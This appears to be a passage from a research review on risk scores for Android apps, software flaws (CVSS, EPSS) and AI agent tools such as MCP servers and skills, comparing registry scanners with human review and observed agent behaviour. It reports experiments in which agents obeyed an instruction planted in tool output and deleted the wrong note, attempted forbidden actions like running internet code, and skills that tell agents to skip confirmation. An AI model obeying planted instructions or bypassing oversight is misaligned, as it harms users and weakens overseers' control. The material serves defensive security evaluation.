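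Most of the malware samples are also old: RiskInDroid took 5,560 of its 6,707 from a collection published in 2014. Malware authors often reissue the same program with small changes, so near-copies may be in both the training and the test data, which would make the classifiers look better than they are.

Even the ordinary apps changed quickly. When Peng and colleagues trained a model on apps from one year and tested it on apps from another, most combinations gave worse results, and they recommended regular retraining. However, for almost every common permission, the share of apps requesting it rose between 2011 and 2012. Retraining a model that scores rarity would therefore give many unchanged apps lower scores, because other developers had started to request the same permissions.

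More recent work suggests that malware authors have also adapted. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025), which covers trends from 2019 to 2023, describes malicious apps that request fewer permissions to avoid detection. A detector that treats a long list of permissions as a sign of malware would miss more of these apps, however accurate it was on older samples. For a score that measures possible damage, the drop in permissions would be a success, because Android enforces permissions and an app that gives one up can do less.

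An app can also gain permissions after installation. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others from the same group without asking again. This still happens in Android 16. A score calculated at installation may therefore understate what the app can do later.

### High CVSS scores and real attacks

In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) put CVSS ratings to a similar test. They compared flaws that attackers had exploited with otherwise similar flaws that attackers had not, a method medical researchers use to study questions such as whether smoking causes cancer. They found that fixing a flaw only because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published demonstration of an attack was a better guide to which flaws to fix,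 and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still.

An earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), gives the counts for three sources of flaws. The table shows how many of the flaws from each source attackers had exploited, according to data from the security company Symantec:

| Source of the flaws | Rated medium or high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
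| National Vulnerability Database | 48 of 960 (5%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) |
| Public collection of demonstrated attacks | 104 of 878 (12%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) |
| Black-market exploit kits | 76 of 93 (82%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The dataset a flaw came from was a far better guide to whether it was exploited than its rating. Even the low-rated flaws in exploit kits, only ten in all, were exploited at a higher rate than the medium- and high-rated flaws in the general database.

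In the general database, about 92% of the exploited flaws had a medium or high rating, but so did 76% of the others. A medium or high rating therefore multiplies the odds of exploitation by only about 1.2, while a low rating cuts them to roughly a third. CVSS is thus more useful for identifying flaws that can wait than urgent ones.

Allodi and Massacci's test may be a little too strict. To make the groups comparable, they matched the samples on some of the ratings that go into a CVSS score, which removes some of the differences the total score could have reflected. Professionals also disagree widely when they rate the same flaw, which would weaken any link between scores and real attacks. But more consistent ratings wouldn't make CVSS a forecast of attacks. Allodi (2020) writes that the CVSS severity rating "only broadly approximates the requirements of a risk metric".

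The individual ratings behind a CVSS score retain some of the information lost in the total. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) prioritises flaws by a measure derived from those ratings, including how much damage an attack does and how hard it is to carry out. This reduced risk at least as much as current best practice, with about half as many fixes. Attackers presumably prefer flaws that give them a lot for little work, and a total score can hide that trade-off.

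### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It learns from recorded attacks, using evidence such as published exploit code and online discussion of the flaw. The first version, which began in 2018, had 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, and the third had about 1,500.

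Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025, compares it with the common policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The firm uses three measures:

- effort: the share of all flaws that a policy says to fix
- coverage: the share of exploited flaws that the policy catches
- efficiency: the share of the fixed flaws that attackers exploit in the following 30 days

The comparison covers about 239,000 published flaws. The first row, which isn't in the firm's comparison, follows from its figures for CVSS:

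| Policy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick flaws at random | 50.7% | 50.7% | about 4% |
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Use EPSS, with the cut-off set for similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

By these figures, compared with a random selection of the same number of flaws, CVSS catches only about one and a half times as many exploited ones, and EPSS catches about twelve times as many. EPSS also reduces the number of flaws to fix from about 121,000 to 14,000. No company has all of these flaws in its systems, so each company's results will depend on which software it runs.

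Version 5 of EPSS, released on June 15, 2026, is better than version 4 at ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of this ability, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for a random guess. The announcement gives no new figures for coverage or efficiency, so version 4's remain the best comparison with CVSS. Empirical Security has an interest in the result because it helps build EPSS and sells services around it, but a slightly favourable choice of data couldn't explain so large a difference from CVSS.

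Another option is to fix the flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known list of these. Working from such a list should be efficient, because each entry rests on evidence of an attack, but the list can't include a flaw until somebody has noticed an attack that used it.

Its coverage depends on what counts as exploitation. Expert Insights' *Vulnerability Prioritization* reports 768 flaws published in 2024 with confirmed exploitation, about 2% of the year's total. Empirical Security collects signs of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws every month, though that figure includes flaws from earlier years. A list limited to confirmed cases would probably miss much of the activity that EPSS is built to predict.

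The underlying records also have gaps. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 flaws with a public identifier but no entry in the official list of vulnerabilities. Any product that relies only on that list misses these flaws, even if attackers are already exploiting them.

EPSS estimates only the likelihood of exploitation, so it can't replace a severity rating. Suppose one flaw has a 50% chance of exploitation and would cost a company $1,000, while another has a 2% chance and would cost $100,000. EPSS alone would rank the first flaw higher, even though its expected loss is $500 and the second flaw's is $2,000. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* likewise recommends using EPSS alongside CVSS.

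### Why tools are a harder case

The results for CVSS apply only partly to tools, because CVSS rates flaws, whereas a permission may be something the user needs. Patching a flaw that attackers would have ignored wastes only the work of patching. Blocking a harmless tool because it can send payments may take away the function the user installed it for. A score threshold that is acceptable for patching may therefore be far too low for blocking tools.

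Flaws also have public identifiers, which let security firms match attacks to them. EPSS depends on thousands of these matches every month. Without a similar record for tools, a formula meant to predict harm from a tool's permissions can use the methods of EPSS but lacks comparable evidence.

Android's permission scores are a closer match because they rate access. But Android has a fixed list of more than 130 permissions and enforces them, while a local MCP server can read private files without declaring anything. So declared permissions probably reveal less about tools than about apps. A high score is probably also easier to avoid, since someone who writes a malicious server may only have to delete a sentence from its description, whereas a malicious app that drops a permission loses the ability that came with it.

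A malware label means that the author intended harm, but with AI agents, a legitimate tool can also do harm because the agent makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in a web page. A test that used only malicious tools as its positive cases would count a warning about a legitimate shell tool as a false alarm, even if an attacker later misused that tool through the agent.

### What a score of possible damage can claim

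These tests are evidence against scores meant to predict malice or attacks, but not against scores meant only to measure possible damage. Peng and colleagues describe a family of more than a thousand nearly identical apps by one developer that show a picture, of Justin Bieber for example, whenever a text message arrives. The app had 17 permissions, including sending texts, reading contacts and intercepting outgoing calls. Its code did nothing obviously malicious, so a high score is a false alarm if the aim is to find malware, though it is correct as a warning about possible damage. The app didn't use its permission to intercept calls, but a later version could have started using it without asking the user again.

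The tests neither refute nor confirm this defence. A fair test would include only apps or flaws that had led to harm, and would check whether losses were greater where the access was greater or the rating higher. None of these studies recorded losses. The comparisons of CVSS with attacks count an exploited flaw once, whether the attackers reached an empty test server or a hospital's patient records.

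Several published claims about risk scores go beyond the damage an app could do. Mallojula and colleagues write that Easy Flashlight's scores indicate that it is "highly malicious in terms of permission usage", but they compared its permissions only with those of similar apps, which supports only the claim that it requests far more than they do. Merlo and Georgiu call RiskInDroid's scores reliable because antivirus programs also flagged some high-scoring apps, but at least 73% of the high-scoring apps from each store were flagged by no more than one program.

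Official guidance on CVSS has included the same mistake. According to Allodi and Massacci, US policies suggested measuring the risk of an individual flaw by its CVSS score and acting accordingly.

One way to avoid the confusion is to report two results. *Android App Classification and Permission Usage Risk Assessment*, from 2018, first uses a classifier to decide whether an app is malicious. If the app passes, it then rates the risk of each permission the app requests. Those ratings again depend on how often other apps in the category request the permission, so they measure how unusual a request is, not how much damage it could do.

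## Scans of whole tool registries

Anyone can scan published tools, even without a record of harm from AI tools. Public registries of MCP servers and agent skills list tens of thousands of tools. Scanning a whole registry avoids the bias of hand-picked examples, but the results still depend on what the scanner reads and what it counts as a warning.

### 97% risky, or 63% in the lowest band

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers. Existing scanners reported 96.89% of them as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also clearly inconsistent with each other.

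*MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports a far more reassuring result. On September 6, 2026, Tim Schipper's scanner, MCP Observatory, put 63% of 74,101 servers in its lowest risk band. The scanner combines keyword searches for permissions with code patterns and records of known flaws. More than half of its 45,525 safety findings come from one code pattern, rated at the lowest severity, so a stricter rule for that pattern alone could change the grades of many servers.

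A combined figure for several scanners also depends on the rule for combining them. If a server counts as risky when any scanner flags it, five scanners that each flagged a random half of all servers would flag 97% of them between them. At the other extreme, Schipper cites a study that flagged 833 of 67,057 servers (1.2%) as vulnerable. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), that study matched patterns in registry entries.

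Most of the servers could have had a real problem even though the share of correct alerts was low. Suppose 40% of alerts are correct. With one alert per server, 40% of the servers would have a real problem, but with four independent alerts per server, 87% would.

### Alerts that people checked

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a search for flaws in the source code of about 19,000 MCP servers. An AI agent based on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and another agent removed obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. A Claude-based agent then examined a random sample of 2,287 and accepted 438. Trend Micro reviewed those by hand and confirmed 93, or 21%.

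That is about 4% of the sample, so the 15,000 reports would include roughly 600 real vulnerabilities. The true number may be higher, because the manual review didn't cover the 1,849 reports that the Claude-based agent had rejected.

In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt searched 433 tools from 33 local servers for suspicious patterns. Only six of the 27 matches were genuine security concerns. Eight were flagged as prompt injections but were ordinary directions about the order in which to call tools. Nine came from a browser-control server and referred to its intended functions, such as taking screenshots and running JavaScript.

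Those nine matches are false alarms in a search for flaws or attacks, but they are correct warnings about possible damage. A hand-checked false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the question the reviewers asked.

### Nothing found, or never examined

Schipper points out that a scanner may have found something in a server, found nothing, or never examined it. Every dashboard he has seen shows "nothing found" and "never examined" in the same green.

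Schipper's scanner had read the source code of 66,212 of the 74,101 servers. If it hasn't read a server's code and the grade would be an A or a B, it shows "insufficient evidence" instead. This applied to 1,944 servers. Another 101 had a bad grade with their code unread. Schipper treats those grades as a minimum level of concern, because reading the code could only make them worse.

The gap is much larger for permissions. The scanner captured the tools of only 33,222 servers, so it had no tool list to search for the other 55% of the collection. It raised no permission flag for 27,352 of the servers it could search, or 82%. Schipper warns against reading the 82% as a share of safe servers, since it only means that a keyword search found no keywords. The searched servers had 15 tools each on average, and Stein classified 36% of MCP tools as action tools, so it would be surprising if four in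 five servers had no access worth flagging.

A similar search of agent skills had nearly the opposite result. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched 64,324 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They looked for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, and 85% of the skills showed signs of at least one. The search patterns are broad and include web addresses, so a link to a manual may count as network access.

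Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from fields in which a skill declares its access, so at most 0.7% of the skills had declared any of the twelve kinds in a form the detector recognised. A score based only on declarations would have had no data for at least 99% of the skills.

### Stale grades

Even a careful grade describes a server as it was on the day of the scan. More than a quarter of Schipper's grades (20,417) were stale on September 6, and another 8,010 were waiting for analysis. Together, the servers in his collection had published an average of 3,657 releases a day over the previous month.

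Registry entries change more slowly. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If every change had affected a different server, 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Only 3.3% of servers got a new description within 30 days.

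Bharti, who runs a scanner that reads these descriptions, tested whether it was enough to recheck the servers whose descriptions had changed most often. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and it couldn't catch newly added servers. Few servers had any history of description changes. Bharti recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the description with each verdict, rescanning whenever the fingerprint changes, and scanning the whole registry from time to time.

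This keeps a verdict on the description up to date, but the server behind it may still change. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, and a developer can rewrite the code or add a tool without editing the description. The code a server runs can also change while its version number stays the same. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which servers fixed at one version silently downloaded new dependencies, the other packages they need to run. A grade for that version would then cover code the scanner had never read.

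### Three scanners on the same skills

ClawHub runs several scanners on each skill, so they can be compared on the same material. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 67,453 skills. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector is one of the three scanners.

| Scanner | What it reads | Share of skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | malware signatures and the reputation of files and web addresses | 7.8% |
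| Static analysis | patterns in code and text, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | instructions, declared capabilities and other information about the skill | 48.7% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three. Agreement between any two scanners was barely better than chance, with a kappa of at most 0.08.

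These numbers make the scanners seem to disagree more than they do. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, so it accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. It also flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. These two scanners both flagged only 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged, but that share couldn't have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did.

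Koc and colleagues also compared the flags with ClawHub's own verdict on each skill. A language model produces that verdict from the three scanners' results and information about the skill's origin and moderation.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
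| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged a much smaller share of the malicious skills than of the clean ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this to what each scanner checks for. Antivirus programs recognise malware in bundled code, while SkillSpector looks for broad or poorly disclosed access. This explains why SkillSpector would miss malware, but not why it would flag malicious skills less often than clean ones, unless the malicious skills ask for unusually little access.

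Missing results may be part of the reason. The study counts a missing result as no flag, and 1,247 skills had no usable result from SkillSpector. Some of the 192 malicious skills that SkillSpector didn't flag may therefore never have been examined.

The 75.3% for suspicious skills is weak evidence for SkillSpector, because the language model saw SkillSpector's results before reaching a verdict. Having people check the disputed cases would be more informative, and Koc and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

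### When disagreement is an error

ClawHub gave clean verdicts to two skills that SkillSpector scored at 100, its maximum. One uses the login from a desktop app to copy a user's meeting notes to local files, and the other handles health data. A user should install neither, according to the score bands in SkillSpector's README. But what both skills do is openly disclosed, and Koc and colleagues consider the warnings and the clean verdicts equally correct.

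Schipper's claim that at most one scanner can be right when several disagree about a server is true only if they check for the same thing. A warning that the notes skill can read private meetings is compatible with a VirusTotal result that finds no malware in it.

If two scanners answer the same yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of skills, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. But the comparison can't show how those errors are split between the scanners, or reveal any skill that both got wrong. To find out, somebody has to establish the right answer for a sample of skills, including some that neither scanner flagged.

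*Agent Smith in Action* avoids part of this problem by comparing only scanners that read source code and report on each tool. It leaves out two that examine configurations, permissions or running servers.

Other comparisons mix the question of what a skill can access with the question of whether it is malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared how the language model GPT-5.3 classified skills from ClawHub with the results of a Cisco scanner that matches patterns in text and code. The model classified 38.8% of the skills as malicious, and Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7%. But the model's instructions covered network communication and credential handling as well as the potential for abuse, so its "malicious" label partly measured access, which many legitimate skills need.

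On another marketplace, Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five agreed on only 33.

Even one scanner's results for one registry can change quickly. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in data from about March 2026, but only 8% in Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May. The registry had grown several times larger, but growth alone could explain the drop only if VirusTotal had flagged fewer than 2% of the newer skills. A change in VirusTotal's criteria, or in how ClawHub interprets its results, seems at least as likely.

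### Scanners against human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgements. In June 2026, 61,990 skills had results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. The three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these skills.

The researchers limited the human check to the 276 skills whose exact files they had in an archive from March. Two reviewers with software security experience labelled 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, then settled disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, for example about privacy or money, but not just because it had access to something sensitive.

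The reviewers flagged 69 of the 180 skills. After weighting the sample to represent all 276, the scanners compared as follows:

| Scanner | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of other skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

VirusTotal flagged concerning skills only somewhat more often than other skills, so its flags would be a poor way to choose skills for review. This isn't a fair test of a malware detector, though, because a skill that handles private data carelessly may contain no malware. Static analysis rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost four in five of the concerning skills.

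The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A count of disagreements between scanners would miss these skills, because all three scanners agreed on them.

The percentages apply to the 276 skills and may not hold for the whole registry. All 276 skills had been unchanged since March, so the sample leaves out newer and recently updated ones. The labels record what two careful readers found worrying, not whether a skill had harmed anyone.

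Other users' opinions do little to fill the gap, because 78% of the 65,175 skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment.

### Reading the rest of the project

Many skills belong to a larger software project that may explain why they need their access. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this on skills that both GPT-5.3 and Cisco's scanner had flagged. They randomly sampled 3,000 of 8,153 pairs of a skill and the repository containing it, and managed to copy 2,887. They then gave a language model extracts from the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files.

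Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious, which is probably right. But a pair counted as suspicious only if the skill fitted its project and the project looked suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into an ordinary project wouldn't have counted, so 0.52% may be too low.

The hand check was also small. Two researchers looked at 18 repositories and judged all of them benign, but the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as about 15%.

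The result doesn't cover ClawHub, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare with. Of the three marketplaces in the study, ClawHub had by far the highest share of skills reported as suspicious, at 46.8%.

Even if a project explains why its skill needs certain access, the possible damage stays the same, so a capability score shouldn't fall.

A trustworthy repository can also change hands. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have registered again. The attacker could then have replaced a skill's content without changing its marketplace listing.

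### Flags on safeguards

Some false alarms occur when a scan misclassifies an instruction that tightens human oversight as one that loosens it. Sanko and Tian (2026) studied both kinds in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*. An instruction to publish code without confirmation loosens oversight, while an instruction never to do so tightens it. They estimate that about one in seventeen English-language skills on GitHub contains a loosening instruction.

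SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner each scanned the skills behind 400 labelled lines, first with pattern-matching rules and then with the language model GPT-5.4 added. In three of the four set-ups, 23% to 29% of the flags on these lines fell on instructions that tighten oversight, compared with 13% for Cisco's scanner with the language model. For example, SkillSpector's rule against excessive autonomy matches "do not auto-approve". A developer could therefore get a better score by deleting a safeguard.

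The researchers chose all 400 lines because they contained words about oversight, so these shares don't apply to scanners' flags in general. The 29% for Cisco's rules is also based on only about seven flags.

Flags on whole skills were hardly more informative. SkillSpector with the language model flagged 90% of the skills whose labelled line loosened oversight and 79% of those whose line tightened it.

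The results depended heavily on the question given to the language model. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 caught 46% of the loosening lines, and 27% of its flags on the 400 lines were correct. When Sanko and Tian gave the same model their own definitions and asked it about oversight, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were correct. Most loosening instructions are for convenience and contain no attack, so a scanner could miss all of them and still be good at finding malicious skills.

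## Experiments that compare declared access with what tools do

Most registry scans examine tools without running them. Anyone who relies on a score from such a scan assumes that the tool's declaration matches its code, and may also assume that agents will use whatever access they have. Several research groups have tested these assumptions by comparing labels and descriptions with source code, and by recording what agents did.

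### Labels and descriptions against the code

MCP annotations are missing far more often than they are wrong. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools from 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry and classed a tool as destructive if any call to it could run arbitrary commands, send messages, move money, or irreversibly delete or overwrite data. An estimated 70% of the destructive tools (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%) had neither a label saying so nor a step where the server asks for confirmation. Another 20% had the label but no confirmation step.

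The researchers used pattern matching to find destructive tools, searching for telltale verbs, labels and descriptions, as many capability scanners do. In the 40 repositories where they listed every tool, the search had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

At least one in ten destructive tools was wrongly labelled read-only or non-destructive and ran without asking anyone. Missing labels matter less under MCP's default, which treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, but that default causes many false alarms. Some tools had matched the search patterns although their effects were reversible or harmless. If applications asked the user about every tool without a safe label, they would ask about 83% of these.

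Two language models did most of the classifying, and two people checked 60 of the tools. In every disagreement about whether a tool was destructive, the models had said it was and the people had said it wasn't, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be right. Few applications act on the labels. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source agent programs, and 39 of them handled a tool the same way with or without a destructive label.

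Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' descriptions, including names and input schemas. The two didn't match for about 1,900 tools (9.93%). The researchers asked a language model whether each description fitted the code and, separately, whether it conflicted with the code, so that the wording of the question wouldn't decide the answer. If the two answers disagreed, they added a third query.

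The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did, such as a search of local and cloud files that covers only local ones. Other descriptions were too vague, described a different task or left out side effects, such as sending the user's query to an outside server. Exaggerated descriptions make a capability score too high, while omitted side effects make it too low. The share of tools whose danger a score would understate is therefore probably much smaller than the 9.93%.

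The rate also depends on what counts as a mismatch. *Agent Smith in Action* tested 100 servers with 754 tools using Cisco's MCP scanner, in a mode that checks whether each tool's code matches its description. At the rate Shi and colleagues found, about 75 tools would have failed. The scanner reported two, and both were false alarms.

### Flaws that no declaration mentions

An honest description of a tool can omit a flaw that the developer doesn't know about. *Exposed by Design* reports live tests of MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. A single researcher confirmed 640 servers, ran the full set of tests on 414 of them and verified 68 flaws by hand.

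One flaw was in a document search tool, which returned far more than it should have when the researcher sent it a manipulated query. Another was in a tool for fetching web pages, which also accepted an internal address of its cloud provider. Both tools would count as read-only in a score based on their descriptions. The evidence for the second flaw is a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the internal address, but doesn't show whether it got an answer.

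Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, but some of those required other credentials. Only one round of measurement separately counted the servers that let anyone call tools without credentials, and it found 106 out of 464.

The study's most alarming number, 687 tools that offer shell commands without authentication, is mostly a count of declared access. The researcher based it on names, descriptions and schemas, and sent only harmless test commands. The declarations are quite good evidence of risk here, because a shell tool that strangers can call is dangerous even if it works exactly as described.

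*Agent Smith in Action* covers many more servers but relies on copies of their source code. Its analysis program, SCAN-MCP, produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws in 10,121 servers. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of these, from 100 servers, on an isolated machine, and succeeded with 124 (83%). That rate may not hold for the rest, because reports involving chains of several tools made up 31% of the total but only 13% of the sample.

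The researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 chains in the sample. They then ran only the last tool of each chain, from the same starting point, and it did not cause the harm in any of the 19 cases. In one kind of chain, a tool that writes files helps an attacker get around a filter on a tool that runs commands, which testing the final tool alone would miss. A capability score might still give a useful warning, since a tool that runs commands normally scores high whatever filter its developer has added.

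### What an agent did with 39 skills

Experiments on skills compare the written instructions with the commands that an agent issues. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) recorded an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 while it followed the documentation of 39 skills from ClawHub. Both work for Pheo, which sells the product they used to classify and block the agent's commands.

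The experiment used one skill per publisher, all with clean results from the registry's scanners. Each skill's documentation had to contain at least one code block with something more specific than an ordinary shell command, so that there was enough to compare. The agent worked in a disposable container. Pheo's software sorted each command into one of 33 classes by its consequences, such as reading credentials, deleting data or running code from the internet. If several classes fitted, it used the most severe.

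| Commands the agent issued | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied word for word from the documentation | 2 | 1.4% |
| Worded differently, but of a class found in the documentation | 92 | 63.9% |
| Of a class found in no code block | 50 | 34.7% |
| Total | 144 | 100% |

A reviewer who read only the code blocks would have failed to anticipate about a third of the commands. But these 50 commands were all generic shell commands, and none was in a more severe class than the documentation had already shown. Including them would not have changed a score that keeps only the most dangerous capability.

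This reassuring result depends partly on Pheo's classifier, which judges one command at a time. In a separate test, it missed all three cases in which somebody had split a dangerous action over several commands, so some of the 50 "generic" commands could have been steps in something more serious. Other researchers can run the classifier but can't read its rules. The sample is also small, and its 50 commands came from only 14 skills. The published confidence interval of 27% to 43% treats the commands as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

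The documentation can also overstate what an agent will do. In a second experiment, Taneja and Weber used 53 skills whose documentation included an action that their product never allows without supervision, usually running code straight from the internet. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of the skills (43%), and the product stopped it every time. With the other 30, it never attempted one in its four turns.

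### One tool, five models

How often a tool does harm can depend more on the model than on the tool. Yao and colleagues built a test server with a tool that deletes notes and has the correct destructive label. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one of them. The list contained a planted instruction to delete another note as well. The researchers tried this 80 times with each of five inexpensive models:

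| Model | Runs in which the agent deleted the wrong note |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |

The tool, its label and its access were the same in all 400 runs, so any capability score would have been the same too. The score would have correctly reflected the possible damage, a lost note, but not the chance of losing it, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

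### Harmful skills and their harmless twins

Collections of malicious and ordinary software usually differ in many ways besides malice. In the Android collections, malware requested nearly twice as many permissions as ordinary apps, so simply counting permissions could partly separate the two. Pairing each harmful skill with a harmless one that has the same purpose and permissions removes most of these differences. A score based only on permissions must rate both skills in a pair the same, so it will withhold the same share of harmful skills as harmless ones. A scanner can do better only if it detects something about the harm itself.

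Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RUNTIMETICKETS*, assembled 60 pairs of harmless and harmful versions of skills from published research collections. In 48 pairs, the harmful version is the harmless skill with malicious text added, and sometimes a script. In 30 of those 48, the two versions typically differ by a single line. In the other 12 pairs, the versions share a name but typically differ by hundreds of lines. Both versions in a pair had the same task and the same permitted destinations for data.

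The researchers ran two scanners on all 120 skills. Cisco's scanner withheld 12 of the 60 harmless skills (20.0%), and NVIDIA's SkillSpector withheld 32 (53.3%). Both let some harmful skills through, but they withheld a much larger share of the harmful versions than of the harmless ones, so they must have detected more than the permissions the two versions share.

Each skill that passed a scanner's fixed rules went on to a language model, which also saw the task, so these results don't measure permission scores alone, or even pattern matching alone. The researchers counted a skill as withheld if a scan didn't finish, which may have raised both rates. SkillSpector also looks for broad access, which a harmless skill can have.

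### Scores for actual use

A score can also rate each call after an agent has made it. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from customers' agents. It gave each call a risk from 1, meaning no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, meaning possible substantial harm. It also rated autonomy from 1 to 10, with low values for agents that follow explicit instructions and high ones for agents that work independently. Claude could see the instructions and conversation that led to the call, which a registry scanner can't. The researchers then averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls:

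| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Claude gave retrieving records twice the risk score of trading cryptocurrency. Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights would reverse that order, because an irreversible action gets ten times the weight of reading internal data. Claude may have had good reasons for its scores, such as small sums or signs that the trades were simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether any of the trades took place.

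About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share is small partly because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. Even a small share can add up over a long task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call.

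Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each rating level and relied on Claude's general judgment, so it advises using the ratings to compare actions and not as precise measurements. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations to check the ratings. Where they could check Claude's labels against other data, they found that Claude had often reported human involvement when there was none, so the finding that 73% of calls had a human in the loop is an upper limit.

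Claude also rated each call in isolation, so the ratings can't show when several harmless-looking calls together leak data. Many of the riskiest groups were probably security tests, which the ratings don't distinguish from real use. The published groups leave out tasks that only a few customers perform, which might include some of the most dangerous ones.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

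Scoring tools on what they do instead of what they can do can also mislead, because observation shows only what happened under the conditions tested, and a small change in those conditions can change the result a lot. In an earlier version of their second experiment, Taneja and Weber saw the agent attempt a forbidden action with only 4 of 54 skills, compared with 23 of 53 later. The main reason was probably that the agent's commands weren't being executed at first, so it used up its turns checking whether its tools worked and never got as far as installing anything. Scores based on that earlier version would have made the skills look fairly safe.

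Skills written to do harm often trigger no harmful action during a test. Gao and colleagues ran unprotected agents with some of their harmful skills, all of which had triggered an attempted attack at least once in earlier trials. The agents attempted the harmful action in only 27.5% of runs. If every skill had that rate and the runs were independent, a harmful skill would still have a 20% chance of triggering no attempt in five test runs.

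Taneja and Weber work out how many clean runs it takes to rule out a given failure rate. If a tool fails with probability ε, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that N clean runs can't exclude with 95% confidence:

| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

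For a tool that sends wire transfers, even 0.5% could be far too high. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use.

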